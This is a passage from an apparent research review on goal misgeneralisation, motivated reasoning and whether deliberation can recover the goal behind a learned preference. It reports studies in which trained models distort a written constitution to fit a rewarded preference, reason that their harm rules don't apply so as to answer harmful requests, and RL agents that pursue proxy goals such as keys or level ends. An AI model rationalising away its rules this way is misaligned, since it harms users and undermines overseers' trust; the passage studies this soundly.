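An explicit goal does much less to counter a preference that training has rewarded. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained the small model Llama 3 8B towards one kind of answer, such as recommending a quick payoff over a larger delayed one. They then gave it a written constitution that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the constitution less and less, and its reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the trained answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which someone starts from a desired conclusion, stresses the reasons for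 it and plays down the rest. The same thing happened when Howe and Carroll trained the model towards delayed payoffs and the constitution favoured quick ones, so the cause was the conflict rather than the content of either preference.

Another language model rated how motivated the reasoning was, and its scores were within one point of a researcher's on a five-point scale in 46 of 50 cases. In the main setup, the model was prompted to give its view of the right answer before working through the principles, which invites justification after the fact. Motivated reasoning usually also increased over training when the model was told directly to follow the constitution, but less smoothly.

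Perhaps a model has to learn the reasons during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this by training GPT-OSS-20B on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from a commitment to American interests. When asked to explain its choices, the model trained on the third cited American outcomes, so it could state the link between its choices and the goal they served.

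The researchers then rewarded each model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, which broke the rule on avoiding harm. The model without a constitution gave harmful answers to 8 percent of these requests at first and 82 percent after 60 training steps. The models with constitutions reached 60 percent after 60 steps and about the same level as the model without one by step 120. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the model without a constitution. Models that had learned reasons for the rules did this about as often, and in the same way, as models that had learned only the rules. Reminding the models of the constitution didn't restore the refusals.

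Another result suggests that training stored the goal separately from the preference meant to serve it. One of the five rules was to prefer certain cheeses that are more common in America, which the value-based constitution justified by American interests. Later training often eroded the models' preference for America, but their preference for the cheeses mostly survived. The researchers found no consistent difference between the constitutions, so the stated reason apparently did little to preserve the cheese preference.

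Khursheed and colleagues note two contrary findings from 2026. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that models are less likely to reinterpret their rules after training on the values behind them, and Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching reasons helps good behaviour carry over to new situations. These findings can be compatible with Khursheed and colleagues' results, since they used deliberately strong opposing rewards and trained each constitution only once, on one small model. Some effects of the constitutions also survived on tasks unlike those in the later training. An explicit goal can therefore restore the link when training hasn't worked against it, but may fail badly when it has.

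### A wrong belief about a means differs from a changed end

The objection that most limits the argument is that KataGo's goal was always to win. It was wrong about which positions win, and evidence can correct that kind of mistake. An agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake has a different goal, so showing it that the keys open nothing gives it no reason to stop collecting them.

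Langosco and colleagues offer human evolution as a comparison. Evolution selected for the number of descendants, but people care more about things like food and love. Many people understand this history and don't take it as a reason to have more children. Deliberation can therefore recover the reason behind a preference and still leave the preference as strong as before.

A Go program can therefore show only that wrong beliefs about means sometimes survive a long search, not whether deliberation would correct a changed end. But a search can't always distinguish such a belief from a changed end. A learned value of 0.5 for a surplus key is the same number whether it comes from a mistaken forecast of chests or from a learned reward for keys. The difference appears only when deliberation reaches an outcome, where the true reward would correct the forecast but a learned reward for keys would not.

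It is also unclear whether the agents in these experiments have goals in the full sense. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) as perhaps among the first to distinguish losing a skill from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues studied mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimisation process and may pursue a goal of its own. Langosco and colleagues say that their own experiments don't demonstrate this. An agent that collects keys may only have a habit of moving towards them.

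Another of their experiments, using the game CoinRun, supports the same conclusion. The agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent had a learned policy that chose actions and a learned value function. The value function gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, but the policy kept moving right, and when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 cases. No single mistaken goal explains both the value estimates and the actions. A search added to this agent would take its priors from the policy and its values from the value function, and neither responds properly to the coin. The search would find the coin only if its lookahead reached the actual reward.

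### When re-deriving the reason should work

The evidence suggests that deliberation can recover the reason behind a learned preference only if it can reach an outcome, its prior does not exclude the options that matter, and the judge of the outcome is independent of that preference. The bound in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* includes the first two conditions, as the error left at the end of the lookahead and the search's failure to find the best plan. The bound also depends on accurate predictions along the way, and it assumes an independent judge.

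**A reachable outcome.** The chest example needed 30 steps to compare two plans and 60 to compare all of them. General reasoning can reduce the number of steps, because a model that applies the rule that keys are useless without chests doesn't need to simulate the plans. This works only if the rule is true in the case at hand.

A search that gives almost no probability to leaving the key behind may never compare that plan with the detour. A chain of thought may also miss the comparison if the question of what the key is for rarely comes up. An instruction to ask that question can help, and this is the part of the problem that the explicit goal solves best.

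**An independent judge.** Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this condition, although their method applies in training. They let an adversary choose the mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, which exposes an agent that ignores the real goal. When a solver computed the best score exactly, the most flexible version of the method held up even when surplus-key mazes made up only 0.001 percent of the original mix. When the method estimated the best score from the agent's own best past score, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The agent had seldom scored well in mazes with few chests, so the estimates there were too low and its failures looked small.

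The independent judge can settle the question with very little information. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that worked out two possible goals from its training, reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level, and showed a person images that distinguished them. The person's single answer, one bit of information, was enough for the agent to go for the coin. A second copy of the same model would be a much poorer judge because it would share the preference under examination, just as KataGo's self-play kept its blind spots because both sides shared them.

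Software with good tests can meet all three conditions, because the tests run quickly and don't depend on the model's preferences. A trained view of which requests are harmful is much harder to check this way. The consequences may occur far outside the conversation, and unless people or fixed rules decide what counts as harm, the model has to judge harm with the same preference it is trying to examine.
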